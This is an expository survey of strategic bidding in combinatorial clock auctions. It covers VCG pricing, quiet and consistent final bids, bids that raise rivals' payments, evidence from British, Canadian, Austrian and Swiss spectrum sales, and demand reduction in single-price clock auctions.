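$$\sum_i \hat v_i(x_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \hat v_i(x_i^*) + p^* \cdot \Big(\sum_i x_i - \sum_i x_i^*\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \hat v_i(x_i^*).$$

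The last step holds because no allocation can hand out more than the supply, which the clock requests already exhaust. The clock allocation therefore has the highest total bid whatever the bidders do in the final round, provided ties go to it. (If the clock stops with some items unclaimed, the bracket can be positive and the final bids may still matter.)

With VCG payments, a bidder can change what it pays only by changing what it wins. Once the clock has cleared the market exactly, a bidder's final bids can't change what it wins, so they affect only what its rivals pay. A bidder who cares only about its own profit is therefore indifferent among all the final bids the rules allow. Levin and Skrzypacz build their analysis of the CCA on this observation, which they credit to Ausubel and Cramton.

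Ties arise in the sealed VCG auction too, but bidders there don't know which of their bids will matter when they submit them, so bidding truthfully is the safe choice. In the CCA, the clock phase removes that uncertainty before bidders submit their final bids.

Truthful bidding in both phases is still an ex-post equilibrium under VCG payments. Honest rivals report their true values in the final round whatever a bidder does in the clock phase. The bidder therefore faces the same prices as in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where it cannot gain by lying.

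The problem is worse with VCG-nearest payments. Take A, B and G again, with values of 7, 6 and 8. The clock stops when G drops out at prices of 5 and 5, leaving A and B with bids of 5 each. G may bid at most 10 for the pair, so A and B are certain to win. If B and G then bid their true values, A pays 1 less by leaving its bid at 5 than by raising it to 7. A would save the same amount in a sealed auction, but would risk losing the item by bidding low. The clock phase removes that risk, so A strictly prefers not to be truthful.

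### Consistent and quiet final bids

Levin and Skrzypacz set that problem aside by studying two bidders who compete for shares of one divisible good and value each extra unit less than the last. VCG payments are already in the core in this setting, so any failure of truthful bidding must come from the link between the clock phase and the final round.

Suppose bidder 2 asks for a share $x$ of the good when the clock price is $2 - x$. At a price of 1.4 it asks for 0.6, which records a bid of 0.84. At a price of 1.5 it asks for 0.5, which records a bid of 0.75. If it adds no bids in the final round, its recorded bids imply that the extra tenth is worth 0.09 to it, or 0.9 per unit, even though it gave up that tenth only as the price rose from 1.4 to 1.5.

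Levin and Skrzypacz call bidder 2 *quiet* if it keeps its bids on larger shares at their clock-phase levels. They call it *consistent* if it raises those bids as far as the activity rule allows, which means bidding about 1.45 per unit for the extra tenth, in line with its clock demand. Bidder 2 gets the same share and pays the same amount in both cases.

Bidder 1 does care, because under VCG the price it pays for each extra unit is the value bidder 2 reports for that unit in its final bids. Suppose bidder 1's marginal value is also $2 - x$. If bidder 2 is consistent, bidder 1's marginal price for a share $x$ is $2 - (1 - x) = 1 + x$, which equals its marginal value at one half. Honest clock bidding gets it that share. If bidder 2 is quiet, the marginal price is only $2 - 2(1 - x) = 2x$, and bidder 1 wants two thirds. To get it, bidder 1 must keep asking for two thirds until the clock price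 reaches 1.67, although the last unit is worth only 1.33 to it. That is safe if bidder 2 is quiet, since the last unit will then cost 1.33, but if bidder 2 is consistent, bidder 1 will have bought too much.

### The best reply and the resulting equilibria

In the general model, bidder $i$ has marginal value $a_i - b_i x$ for a share $x$. Each bidder knows its own $a_i$ but not its rival's. Its clock demand follows a straight line, so that it asks for $x$ when the price is

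$$d_i(x) = \alpha_i - \beta_i x,$$

and its marginal bid in the final round is

$$\hat v_i'(x) = d_i(x) - \gamma_i \beta_i x.$$

The parameter $\gamma_i$ runs from 0 for a consistent bidder to 1 for a quiet one. Levin and Skrzypacz assume that both bidders know the values of $\gamma_i$ and $b_i$. They also exclude strategies that react to the rival's bids, so the results don't depend on threats.

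If bidder 1 wins $x$, the clock must have stopped where both demand lines meet, at $d_1(x) = d_2(1-x)$. Bidder 1's payment is the highest value bidder 2 bids for any share, minus bidder 2's bid for the share it wins:

$$\max_y \hat v_2(y) - \hat v_2(1-x).$$

The maximum does not depend on $x$, so the price of a little more is $\hat v_2'(1-x)$. Bidder 1 wants this to equal its own marginal value:

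$$a_1 - b_1 x = d_2(1-x) - \gamma_2 \beta_2 (1-x).$$

Replacing $d_2(1-x)$ with $d_1(x)$ gives the best reply,

$$d_1(x) = a_1 - b_1 x + \gamma_2 \beta_2 (1-x).$$

Bidder 1's best response is to report its true demand plus a mark-up, which is zero only if bidder 2 is consistent. The formula contains $\gamma_2$ and $\beta_2$ but not $a_2$, so the same response is best whatever bidder 2's value is.

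Bidder 2's best reply has the same form. Matching the slopes gives $\beta_1 = b_1 + \gamma_2\beta_2$ and $\beta_2 = b_2 + \gamma_1\beta_1$, and solving these two equations yields Levin and Skrzypacz's Proposition 1. For any $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ whose product is below 1, there is an ex-post equilibrium with

$$d_i(x) = a_i - b_i x + k_i(1-x), \qquad k_i = \frac{\gamma_j(b_j + \gamma_i b_i)}{1 - \gamma_i\gamma_j},$$

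where $j$ is the other bidder. The CCA thus has a whole range of ex-post equilibria, and truthful bidding is the one with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0$. If both bidders are completely quiet, each mark-up calls for a larger one in reply and no equilibrium of this kind exists, although adding a small third bidder who doesn't bid strategically would restore one.

The mark-up is largest for small shares and zero for the whole supply. A bidder with low values, who ends up with a small share, therefore exaggerates more than its stronger rival. When both bidders have the same $b$ and the same $\gamma$, bidder 1's share is

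$$x_1 = \frac12 + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{a_1 - a_2}{2b},$$

which moves from the efficient share towards one half as $\gamma$ rises.

When $a_1 = 1.6$, $a_2 = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, efficiency requires bidder 1 to get 0.7. If $\gamma = 0.5$ for both bidders, then $k = 1$ and their clock demands are $2.6 - 2x$ and $2.2 - 2x$, which meet when bidder 1 has 0.6. The table adds a case in which only bidder 1 is partly quiet.

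| Final bids | Bidder 1's share | Final clock price | Total value | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both consistent | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.190 | 0.61 |
| Both at $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.180 | 0.27 |
| Only bidder 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.170 | 0.54 |

When both bidders are partly quiet, the loss of total value is only about 0.8%, and it stays below 3.4% even as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Both exaggerate their demand, which raises the clock price by more than half. But revenue falls by more than half, because neither bids much for what the other wins. Levin and Skrzypacz prove that expected revenue always falls as $\gamma$ rises in symmetric equilibria of this kind. In asymmetric ones, it can be higher or lower than under truthful bidding.

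The last row shows why bidders cannot easily correct the problem. Bidder 1's profit is 0.39, compared with 0.49 when both are consistent, because bidder 2 expects quiet final bids and claims a larger share. Bidder 1 would do better if bidder 2 expected consistent bids, but by the final round bidder 2 already has its share, and bidder 1 no longer gains from being consistent.

The truthful equilibrium therefore requires both bidders to state their true demand throughout the clock phase. In the final round, each must raise its bids on every share larger than the one it has won, exactly to the limit its honest clock bids allow, and expect the other to do the same. Neither needs to know the other's values, so the equilibrium meets the ex-post standard. But each bidder does need to predict how its rival will choose among final bids that are all equally profitable for that rival.

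### What bidders did

Published bids show that companies have made this choice in very different ways. Levin and Skrzypacz collected evidence from several sales, starting with two in Britain in 2008 that together raised about £10 million. In the auction of frequencies between 10 and 40 GHz, ten bidders competed for 27 licences over 17 clock rounds, but only two submitted many final bids. All but one placed their highest final bid on the bundle they already held or on part of it. Most therefore expressed no value for more spectrum, even though they had asked for more when prices were lower. In the L Band auction, six of the eight bidders added final bids on at most two packages.

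Much more money was at stake in Britain's 2013 sale of spectrum for 4G mobile networks, which raised more than £2 billion. The table lists the five winners.

| Bidder | Packages in clock phase | Packages in final round | Payment (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | 11 | 94 | 791 |
| EE | 6 | 48 | 589 |
| Telefónica | 7 | 6 | 550 |
| H3G | 7 | 12 | 225 |
| Niche (BT) | 7 | 89 | 186 |

Vodafone came close to the consistent strategy. In round 37 it had cut its request in one band from four licences to three at £87.6 million each, and in the final round it valued a fourth licence at £87.6 million. Telefónica had asked for similar amounts of spectrum during the clock phase. In the final round, it added four packages and raised its bids on two others. The five clock bids it left unchanged offered less money for more spectrum than one of its new bids, so they could neither win nor affect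 anyone's payment. Telefónica bid far less for extra spectrum than the prices at which it had given that spectrum up.

In Canada's 2014 auction, Bell and Telus each bid on close to 500 packages in the final round, at essentially the highest amounts the rules allowed. Their main rival, Rogers, submitted only one bid in that round, which raised its offer for the package it was already winning. Rogers paid much more for its licences than Bell and Telus paid for theirs. The payment rule may partly explain this, because the final bids of Bell and Telus helped set Rogers's price, while Rogers had almost no effect on theirs.

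These records can show that a bidder's clock bids and final bids do not fit the same valuation, but not which set is false. Telefónica may have understated the value of extra spectrum in the final round, or exaggerated its demand in the clock rounds, as the model predicts for a bidder who expects quiet rivals. It may also have seen no reason to work out values that could not affect its own result.

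Bids at the legal maximum are just as hard to interpret. A bidder who was honest throughout the auction would submit them, but so would one who wanted its rivals to pay as much as possible. Kroemer and colleagues found that bidders in the British 4G and Canadian auctions had departed substantially from straightforward bidding in the clock phase, and that a surprisingly large number of final bids were at the limit. They take this as a sign that these earlier inconsistencies had prevented bidders from stating their full values, as happened to the bidder who valued two licences at 16 but could bid only 15.

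Inconsistent clock bids need not be strategic either. Kroemer and colleagues point out that bidders may reach budget limits, or revise their own values as they learn what others are willing to pay. Both violate the standard model of a bidder and leave "truthful" bidding without a single clear definition, so the data can't confirm or rule it out.

Consultants who advised bidders have less doubt that strategy played a part. NERA, an economics consultancy whose experts had worked on more than ten CCAs, called it a myth that straightforward bidding is always best in them, using the Irish, British and Austrian 4G sales as case studies. It made this claim in a report for Telefónica UK, which submitted it to the regulator Ofcom during a consultation on annual licence fees. Telefónica had an interest in how Ofcom interpreted auction bids, so the report is better evidence of what advisers knew to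 be possible than of why particular companies bid as they did.

### Stronger activity rules

Ausubel and Baranov accept that the CCA's activity rules conflict with its pricing. When those rules are strict, bidders know they will keep their clock bundles, so they have little reason to take care over their final bids, even though those bids determine payments. Ausubel and Baranov's main remedy is to abolish points and test all of a bidder's clock bids together.

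Comparing rounds two at a time misses some contradictions. A bidder might reveal that it prefers bundle X to Y in one round, Y to Z in another and Z to X in a third, even though no two of these rounds contradict each other. The bidder could later reach a dead end, where the rules allow it only to drop out. Ausubel and Baranov propose accepting a bid only if the bidder's whole history contains no such loop, a condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They prove that this rule always permits truthful bidding and never leads to a dead end. Software can check it quickly even for long histories. In *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions* (2020), they find that points work well when all the items are identical and reasonably well when they are substitutes. Points are thus least suitable for complements, which are the reason for package bidding.

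In practice, an auctioneer would probably also assume that profit is value minus price. The test is then whether any single valuation could explain all of a bidder's clock bids. That may be too strict for an honest bidder with a limited budget, and Ausubel and Baranov suggest relaxing the rule for such bidders. A bidder who learns from its rivals and revises its valuation of the spectrum would still have trouble passing.

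The proposal also affects the final round, because an algorithm can use the clock bids to fill in the final ones. In Levin and Skrzypacz's model, this would amount to requiring that a bidder's final bids make every bundle it chose in the clock phase its most profitable choice at that round's prices. If a bidder asked for a share $x$ at price $p$, its marginal final bid at $x$ must then equal $p$. This forces $\gamma$ to zero, which eliminates quiet bidding.

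Other changes leave the bidder more freedom. For its next auction, which had 318 licences, Canada decided to let bidders state values for extra licences on top of their final clock bundle and have the auctioneer combine them. This makes a full set of final bids much easier to prepare, but doesn't strengthen the incentive to bid truthfully. Ausubel and Baranov also suggest calculating the most a bidder could still have to pay for its clock bundle, given the others' bids and the activity rule. The auctioneer would reduce the bidder's bid to that amount and charge the reduced bid. Final bids would then help decide who wins but not what rivals pay.

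Another option is to make the clock result less secure, for instance by discounting clock bids so that final bids can overturn them. Bidders would again have a reason to think carefully about their final bids, but less reason to reveal anything before then. Ausubel and Baranov warn that if the final round could change the outcome substantially, the CCA would in effect become a sealed-bid auction.

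GARP avoids that trade-off for quiet bidders, but Levin and Skrzypacz note that it does not prevent another kind of manipulation. A bidder can exaggerate its demand in the clock phase and then submit final bids that match the exaggeration. All those bids are consistent with some valuation, though not the bidder's own, so a rule that checks only for consistency allows them.

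## Bids that cannot win but raise what rivals pay

A bidder that exaggerates its demand in the clock phase, and then submits final bids to match, can raise what a rival pays without changing its own result. A bidder that even slightly prefers its rival to pay more will do this whenever it is safe, so truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium of the CCA, even with VCG payments.

### Why a bidder may want its rivals to pay more

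*Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) gives two reasons why a bidder may want its rivals to pay more. First, mobile operators have to invest heavily in their networks after an auction, and a company that has spent more on licences may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it a weaker competitor. Second, nobody can say precisely what spectrum is worth, so directors and shareholders tend to judge a bidding team by what rivals paid for similar licences. A team whose rival paid far less looks incompetent, even if its own price was reasonable.

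The first reason is open to dispute. In *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014), the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR points out that a licence payment is a sunk cost, which in standard theory has no effect on a company's later prices or output. A high payment therefore weakens a rival only if it makes borrowing harder. The second reason does not depend on the rival's ability to borrow.

Economists usually model the preference for making rivals pay more as a tie-breaker. A bidder maximizes its own profit and chooses the strategy that makes rivals pay more only when two strategies are equally profitable. This would rarely matter in an auction where each bid might win, but such ties are common in the final round of a CCA.

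### The manoeuvre

The two bidders in Levin and Skrzypacz's model have marginal values of $1.6 - x$ and $1.2 - x$ for a share $x$ of the good. If both bid honestly, the clock stops at a price of 0.9, with bidder 1 asking for 0.7 and bidder 2 for 0.3, and bidder 1 pays 0.385. Now suppose bidder 1 bids honestly, the auctioneer announces total demand after every round, and bidder 2 wants bidder 1 to pay as much as possible.

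1. Bidder 2 asks for the whole supply from the start. It doesn't risk winning it, because the clock cannot stop while bidder 1 still wants something. Subtracting its own request from the total tells it how much bidder 1 wants.
2. When the price reaches 0.9, bidder 1's request has fallen to 0.7. Bidder 2 now drops straight to 0.3, its honest demand, and the clock stops.
3. In the final round, the activity rule lets bidder 2 bid up to 0.9 per unit for the 0.7 it has just given up. It therefore bids 0.63 more for the whole supply than for its own share, although the true difference in value is 0.385.

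The large bid cannot win, but under the VCG formula it raises bidder 1's payment from 0.385 to 0.63. Bidder 2's own share and payment stay the same. This works only because bidder 2 waits until the last moment. If it had reduced its demand gradually, the rule would have limited its bid for each extra bit of the good to the price at which it gave that bit up.

### How the target defends itself

A bidder who expects this treatment will not bid honestly. Bidder 2 drops to its honest demand as soon as that fits into what bidder 1 leaves. If bidder 1 takes a share $x$, the clock therefore stops at

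$$p = a_2 - b_2(1-x),$$

and bidder 1 pays this price on its entire share, $p \cdot x$ in total. Asking for slightly more now costs bidder 1 the price of the extra amount and also raises the price of everything else it buys, so the marginal cost is $p + b_2 x$. Setting this equal to bidder 1's marginal value, $a_1 - b_1 x$, gives its best clock demand:

$$d_1(x) = a_1 - (b_1 + b_2)\,x.$$

This is Levin and Skrzypacz's Proposition 2. Bidder 1 understates its demand, and the understatement grows with its share. The formula does not contain $a_2$, so the same reply is best whatever bidder 2's value is.

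In the example, bidder 1 bids as if its marginal value were $1.6 - 2x$. Its share falls from 0.7 to 0.47, and 4.6% of the total value is lost. The table assumes that bidder 1's final bids match its clock demand.

| | Bidder 1's share | Total value | Seller's revenue | Bidder 1's profit | Bidder 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.70 | 1.190 | 0.610 | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Bidder 2 predatory, bidder 1 honest | 0.70 | 1.190 | 0.855 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
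| Bidder 2 predatory, bidder 1 defends itself | 0.47 | 1.136 | 0.422 | 0.327 | 0.387 |

Predatory bids raise revenue only if the target does not expect them. When bidder 1 anticipates them, revenue falls below its level under truthful bidding and bidder 2's profit more than quadruples. A reputation for driving up rivals' prices can therefore be valuable even to a company that does not care what its rivals pay.

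The result depends on treating the two bidders differently. Janssen and Kasberger (2019), in *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction*, object that the model restricts bidder 1 to linear demand, and that it is unclear why a bidder would accept this limit when it could use the same tactics against its rival. Levin and Skrzypacz also considered two predatory bidders, but they kept both demands linear and allowed final bids that exceed what the activity rules would then permit.

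### What happens when both bidders do it

In Janssen and Kasberger's model, both bidders can choose any clock demand and must follow the actual auction rules. Each bidder knows the range of its rival's possible values, but during the clock phase it learns nothing about the rival's demand except that the clock is still running.

The paper's first result is that no efficient equilibrium exists in which the final clock price always reveals the rival's value. Such an equilibrium would require each bidder to bid honestly in the clock phase over every share it might efficiently win. Suppose each bidder's $a$ can be anything from 1.2 to 1.6, with $b = 1$, and bidder 2 has the lowest value, 1.2. Bidder 2 asks for everything until the price reaches 0.8, then switches to its honest demand.

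If bidder 1's value is 1.6, the clock still stops at 0.9 and bidder 1 notices nothing, but bidder 2 can now raise bidder 1's payment from 0.385 to 0.565. If bidder 1's value is only 1.2, the clock runs to 0.8 instead of stopping at 0.7, where each bidder would have received half the supply. At 0.8 each asks for 0.4, so a fifth of the good is left over. Bidder 2 can fix this by bidding its true values for larger shares in the final round. Each bidder then gets half, and bidder 2 pays what it would have paid without the deviation.

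A strong bidder thus pays more if it reveals its strength. Janssen and Kasberger compare this to the ratchet effect in long-term contracts, where an employee who shows how much they can do in the first year may face a tougher target in the second. The employee therefore holds back, and the strong bidder bids like a weaker one in the clock phase. In an auction, however, each bidder exploits the other and is also exploited, and how far it can exploit the other depends on its own earlier bids.

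Efficient equilibria can still exist if the clock reveals less. In one, both bidders ask for the whole supply until the price reaches a threshold, then report their true demand. A threshold of 0.9 sustains this equilibrium when values are between 1.2 and 1.6. Bidders with values of 1.6 and 1.2 get their efficient shares of 0.7 and 0.3, but they pay the full clock price on every unit, or 0.63 and 0.27. The seller earns 0.90 instead of 0.61. Bidder 1 can't lower its payment by asking for less early on, because bidder 2's demand keeps the clock running to 0.9 regardless.

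For this threshold, the highest and lowest values of $a$ may differ by at most about $0.41b$. Janssen and Kasberger's second main result is that if these values differ by more than $b$, so that the strongest possible bidder should win everything from the weakest, no efficient equilibrium exists in which bidders with the same value use the same strategy. Efficiency then requires the weakest bidders to drop out at their honest exit price. If the clock runs past that price, a strong bidder learns that its rival is not one of the weakest, so it can safely raise its bid on the whole supply. A rival somewhat stronger than the weakest expects this and reduces its demand at exactly that price to stop the clock. The activity rule then prevents it from bidding its full value for the larger shares it gave up, which makes the allocation inefficient.

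The loss can be large. Suppose $b = 1$ and values run from 1 to 2.5. In one equilibrium, bidders with values below 1.5 ask for everything until the price reaches 0.75 and then drop to zero, while stronger bidders continue. Two bidders with values just below and just above 1.5 should get half each, for a total value of about 1.25. Instead, the slightly stronger one wins everything, worth about 1.00 to it, and 20% of the value is lost. (Here the auctioneer announces total demand in the last clock round.)

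With the same spiteful bidders, a sealed VCG auction always has an efficient equilibrium, however uncertain they are about each other, but the payments are still inflated. Bidder 2 still wants to inflate its bid for the whole supply, but it has learned nothing about bidder 1, so an inflated bid might win. If the lowest possible value is 1.2, the most it can safely bid is 0.95, the total value the two would create if bidder 1 were as weak as possible. It bids truthfully on every smaller share, since it might win some of them and would gain nothing by inflating its bids on the rest. In the example, the payments are 0.635 and 0.315, so the seller earns 0.95, slightly more than in the CCA equilibrium.

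Ausubel and Baranov's GARP rule would not help the CCA much here, since Janssen and Kasberger note that none of their equilibria violates it.

### Calculating a safe bid in the final round

Janssen and Karamychev analyse the same tactic with separate licences and three bidders. There are two frequency bands with three blocks each, and no bidder may win more than three blocks. Each bidder values one block in each band at 40, two blocks in the first band and one in the second at 46.5, and one block in the first and two in the second at 50. Other bundles are worth nothing. If everyone bids honestly, the clock stops with each bidder asking for one block in each band, at prices of 7 and 5.

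The activity rule now lets each bidder offer at most 7 more for the 46.5 bundle than for its final clock bundle, and at most 11 more for the 50 bundle. The other two bidders can take bidder 1's two blocks only by winning these larger bundles, and together they can add at most 18 for them. Bidder 1 is therefore safe if it bids at least 18 for its final clock bundle. The others can make the same calculation. Once everyone has a safe bid, nobody can win a larger bundle by accident, so everyone can bid the maximum on larger bundles to raise the others' payments.

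Bidders can also bid on three blocks in a single band, though none of them wants that package. The limits on these bids are even higher and total 23. A bidder who foresees this has a reason to keep asking for the larger bundle in the clock phase, which relaxes the limits further.

| Behaviour | Price each bidder pays |
|---|---|
| Honest clock phase, no new final bids | 5 |
| Honest bids in both phases | 16.5 |
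| Largest permitted bids on bundles the bidders value | 18 |
| Largest permitted bids on all bundles | 23 |
| The same, after prolonging the clock phase | at least 39 |

In the last row, the bidders pay almost all of the 40 that their licences are worth to them. Each would be better off if all held back, but each prefers to keep bidding this way whatever the others do. In a sealed VCG auction, no activity rule caps rivals' bids, so nobody can calculate a safe bid, and bidding on unwanted bundles is much riskier. *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* (2016), the published version, likewise attributes the problem to bidders learning from the clock phase which bids above value cannot win.

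The example relies on strong assumptions, namely that the bidders know each other's values and expect each other to follow the same chain of reasoning. If one of them doesn't make itself safe, the other two may win three blocks in a single band, which neither can use. After a long clock phase, such a mistake could cost each of them 59 or more.

### Austria, 2013

Austria sold 28 blocks of mobile spectrum for €2.01 billion in September and October 2013. The bidders were the country's three remaining network operators, as Hutchison had just taken over the fourth, Orange. No bidder could win more than half the spectrum. A1 Telekom won the maximum of 14 blocks for €1.03 billion, T-Mobile won nine for €654 million, and Hutchison won five for €330 million.

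RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013), a press release issued a week after the auction, reports that the clock phase lasted 72 rounds. When the total price of the spectrum had reached €1.4 billion, the bidders were still asking for 130% of the supply. The regulator had been hiding total demand to prevent collusion, but in round 39, with the total price at about €1.5 billion, it decided to reveal more so that bidders could reconcile their requests sooner. To its surprise, they continued as before. The clock phase ended with the total price at just over €2 billion, but under the payment rule the winners would have paid only about €770 million based on the bids made up to that point.

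In the final round, the three companies submitted more than 4,000 bids. Over 65% were for the largest bundles the rules allowed, each covering about half the spectrum, and these bids came close to the price limits. On smaller bundles, the companies sometimes bid only 60 to 70% of the limits. RTR calculated that without the bids on very large bundles, revenue would have been about €1 billion, roughly half of what the companies actually paid.

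Janssen and Kasberger note that payments in Austria were almost equal to the final clock prices. Under VCG, honest bidders who value each extra block less than the last would pay less than that. In the example, the two honest bidders pay 0.61 when the clock price is 0.90. Bidders do pay the full clock price in Janssen and Kasberger's equilibrium where both sides ask for everything until a threshold. Levin and Skrzypacz's defensive bidder fits Austria less well, since it would have reduced its demand early and lowered revenue.

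### Other explanations for the Austrian bids

Two of the winners challenged the result in court, and operators complained that fear had driven up prices. Two companies could in principle have taken half the spectrum each and left the third with nothing. The operators said that one bidder had narrowly avoided this, and that bidders had to protect themselves by bidding excessively or trying to shut out a rival. The Administrative Court confirmed the result in December 2014.

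RTR replied that large bids offer no such protection. A rival shuts a company out if the extra amount it bids for a large bundle over a small one exceeds the company's own bid for a small bundle. The company can therefore protect itself by bidding more for the small bundle, and the rules let it raise its bid on its final clock bundle without limit. By round 58, all three companies had reduced their requests enough to leave room for each other, and each could calculate a safe bid. If RTR is right, fear of being shut out explains high bids on the bundles the companies expected to win, but not thousands of bids on much larger ones.

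Those bids may have been truthful. RTR notes that a company with seven blocks in the 1800 MHz band can run two generations of technology side by side, so a large bundle can be worth more than its blocks are worth separately. That would also explain bids near the limit on large bundles and well below it on small ones. A1 won a bundle of the maximum size, so not every bid of this kind was sure to lose. The regulator also expected the recent merger to have raised profits and therefore the value of spectrum. But it conceded that bidders may have wanted to drive up their competitors' costs.

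RTR's other arguments are weaker. It argues that the licences must have been worth more than the companies paid, because every winner paid less than it bid. This follows only if no winner bid more than the licences were worth to it, and a company trying to make itself safe might have bid more than that, expecting to pay less than it bid. RTR also points out that KPN and Vodafone paid more per unit of spectrum in the Netherlands in 2012. That auction was also a CCA, so the comparison does not rule out that bidders used the same tactics in both.

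Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had warned of "risk-free bids" in the final round, but it doubted that price driving explained the Austrian result because the clock had stopped with unclaimed spectrum in two of the three bands. The final clock allocation was therefore not secure, and large bids could have won. Janssen and Kasberger answer that their equilibria often end with unclaimed supply, and bidders still raise each other's payments. They do not claim that theirs is the only possible explanation of the Austrian result.

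Lawrence Ausubel, one of the CCA's designers, has addressed part of this argument through his company, Power Auctions. In 2015 it told Ofcom, on behalf of Hutchison's British subsidiary, that a clock auction that hides demand is basically a sealed-bid auction. If so, hiding demand should make predatory bids as risky as they are under sealed VCG. Janssen and Kasberger disagree, because bidders can still learn about their rivals from how long the clock runs.

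The Austrian records contain the bids and payments but not the companies' true values, so they cannot be used to determine whether the wrong companies won the spectrum. The operators' resulting shares of all mobile spectrum were close to their market shares (A1, for instance, had 43% of the spectrum and 44% of the market), but market share does not measure what another block is worth to an operator. Higher payments alone do not reduce efficiency, since they only move money from the companies to the state. Efficiency would fall only if bidders changed their demand to attack a rival or to defend themselves, and the evidence for that is theoretical.

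### Switzerland, 2012

In Switzerland's CCA the year before, one winner, Sunrise, paid much more than the others for comparable spectrum. Janssen and Kasberger (2016), a working paper with the same title as their later article, shows how predatory bidding could produce such a gap between two nearly identical bidders. If one bidder's value is just above a threshold and the other's is just below it, one of them keeps bidding for the whole supply until the clock price is much higher than the price at which the other stops. Each wins about half the supply, but the one that stopped later can submit a much larger bid to raise the other's payment.

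A tight budget could have the same effect without any spite. Janssen and Karamychev note that a company unable to bid beyond its budget cannot bid much more for large bundles than for small ones, so its rivals pay little for their licences. If the rivals have more money, their bids on large bundles still raise the price the budget-limited company pays.

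## Clock auctions with one price per item: why bidders ask for less

The CCA's final round lets bidders raise each other's payments without raising their own. A simpler clock auction omits that round, so it ends when the clock stops, and winners pay the final clock price for every unit. *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) traces one such format, Clock Plus, to Singapore's 2013 sale of 4G spectrum. NERA, which organised that sale, thought a CCA would give established operators too much of an advantage. France used a version with a single type of licence to sell 5G spectrum in 2020.

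A bidder whose demand keeps the price rising raises it for everyone, including itself. This makes it expensive to drive up a rival's payment, but it also gives a bidder who wants several units a reason to ask for fewer.

### One unit or several

With one item for sale, a straightforward bidder stays in until the price reaches its value for the item. No other strategy does better, because leaving earlier can only lose the item and staying longer can only win it at a loss. Zeroual and colleagues also cite a proof that straightforward bidding is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium when each bidder wants one unit and doesn't mind which. A winner would like a lower price, but it can reduce its demand only by giving up its single unit.

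Suppose two identical licences are for sale. Bidder 1 values each at 10, and bidder 2 wants only one, which it values at 8. The clock price starts at zero.

| Bidder 1 asks for | Final price | Bidder 1's profit | Bidder 2's profit | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, as honesty requires | 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| One, from the start | about 0 | about 10 | about 8 | about 0 | 18 |

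If bidder 1 asks for both licences, total demand is three until bidder 2 drops out at a price of 8. If it asks for one, demand equals supply in the first round and the auction ends. The second licence is worth 10 to bidder 1 but adds 16 to its bill, because asking for it also raises the price of the first. Bidder 1 therefore gains by understating its demand even though bidder 2 bids truthfully, so truthful bidding is not an ex-post equilibrium. Under VCG, bidder 1 would pay 8 for both licences and make a profit of 12, so it would have no reason to ask for only one.

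A high enough opening price would remove bidder 1's incentive to ask for less. If the clock started at 7, asking for one licence would earn bidder 1 only 3, and it would do better to keep asking for both. The break-even opening price is 6, but a seller would need to know the bidders' values to find it.

Bidder 1 needs some of the same knowledge. If bidder 2's value were 3 instead of 8, bidder 1 would earn 14 by asking for both licences and 10 by asking for one. Bidder 1's best bid therefore depends on what it believes about its rival, which designers hoped to avoid by aiming for an ex-post equilibrium.

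Demand reduction does not always harm efficiency. Suppose bidder 1's second licence is worth only 5 to it. The efficient allocation is then one licence each, and truthful bidding produces it at a price of 5 per licence. If bidder 1 asks for one licence from the start, the allocation is the same but revenue falls from 10 to almost nothing. Riedel and Wolfstetter (2004), in *Immediate Demand Reduction in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions*, found that bidders cut their demand to the efficient allocation at once, ending the auction in the first round, when they know each other's values, each extra unit is worth less than the last, the price steps are small, and the efficient allocation gives everyone at least one unit. Under these conditions, this is the only outcome that survives repeated elimination of dominated strategies. The result does not cover the original example, where the efficient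 allocation gives bidder 2 nothing.

Yoon (2024) studies bidders who, like bidder 1, value every unit equally up to a limit. The paper also finds equilibria in which some of these bidders give up part of their demand to buy the rest at a lower price.

### Why more competition doesn't remove the incentive

Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) prove the general result on demand reduction in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*. Their theorems concern sealed auctions in which every winner pays the same price per unit, set by the highest losing bid. They expect most of the results to carry over to rising-price auctions where identical items end up at the same price.

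In the simplest example, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder values both units equally, at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Suppose bidder 2 bids its true value for one unit and zero for the other. Bidder 1, with value $v$, bids $v$ for its first unit and must choose a bid $b$ for its second.

Raising $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ wins the second unit if bidder 2's value lies between $b$ and $b + \varepsilon$. This has probability $\varepsilon/100$ and is worth about $v - b$. But if bidder 2's value is higher than that, $b$ is the highest losing bid, and bidder 1 pays $\varepsilon$ more for its first unit. The expected change in profit is

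$$\frac{\varepsilon}{100}(v-b) - \frac{100-b}{100}\,\varepsilon = -\frac{100-v}{100}\,\varepsilon,$$

which is negative for every $b$ as long as $v$ is below 100. Bidder 1 should therefore bid zero for its second unit, and by the same reasoning so should bidder 2. Each gets one unit for nothing. The total value averages 100, compared with 133 if the bidder with the higher value always won both units.

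Both bidders bidding their true value for both units is also an equilibrium, and it is efficient. If bidder 2 keeps bidding for both units, bidder 1 cannot get one cheaply by giving up the other, because bidder 2's bid for a second unit sets the price. Ausubel and colleagues consider the two equilibria equally plausible.

Their main theorem assumes that values are private and independent, that each bidder values every unit equally up to some capacity, and that any bidder's rivals could together absorb the whole supply. Under these assumptions, an efficient equilibrium exists only if all bidders have the same capacity and that capacity divides the supply exactly. The two-licence example doesn't meet the assumption about rivals, which is why its price fell to zero.

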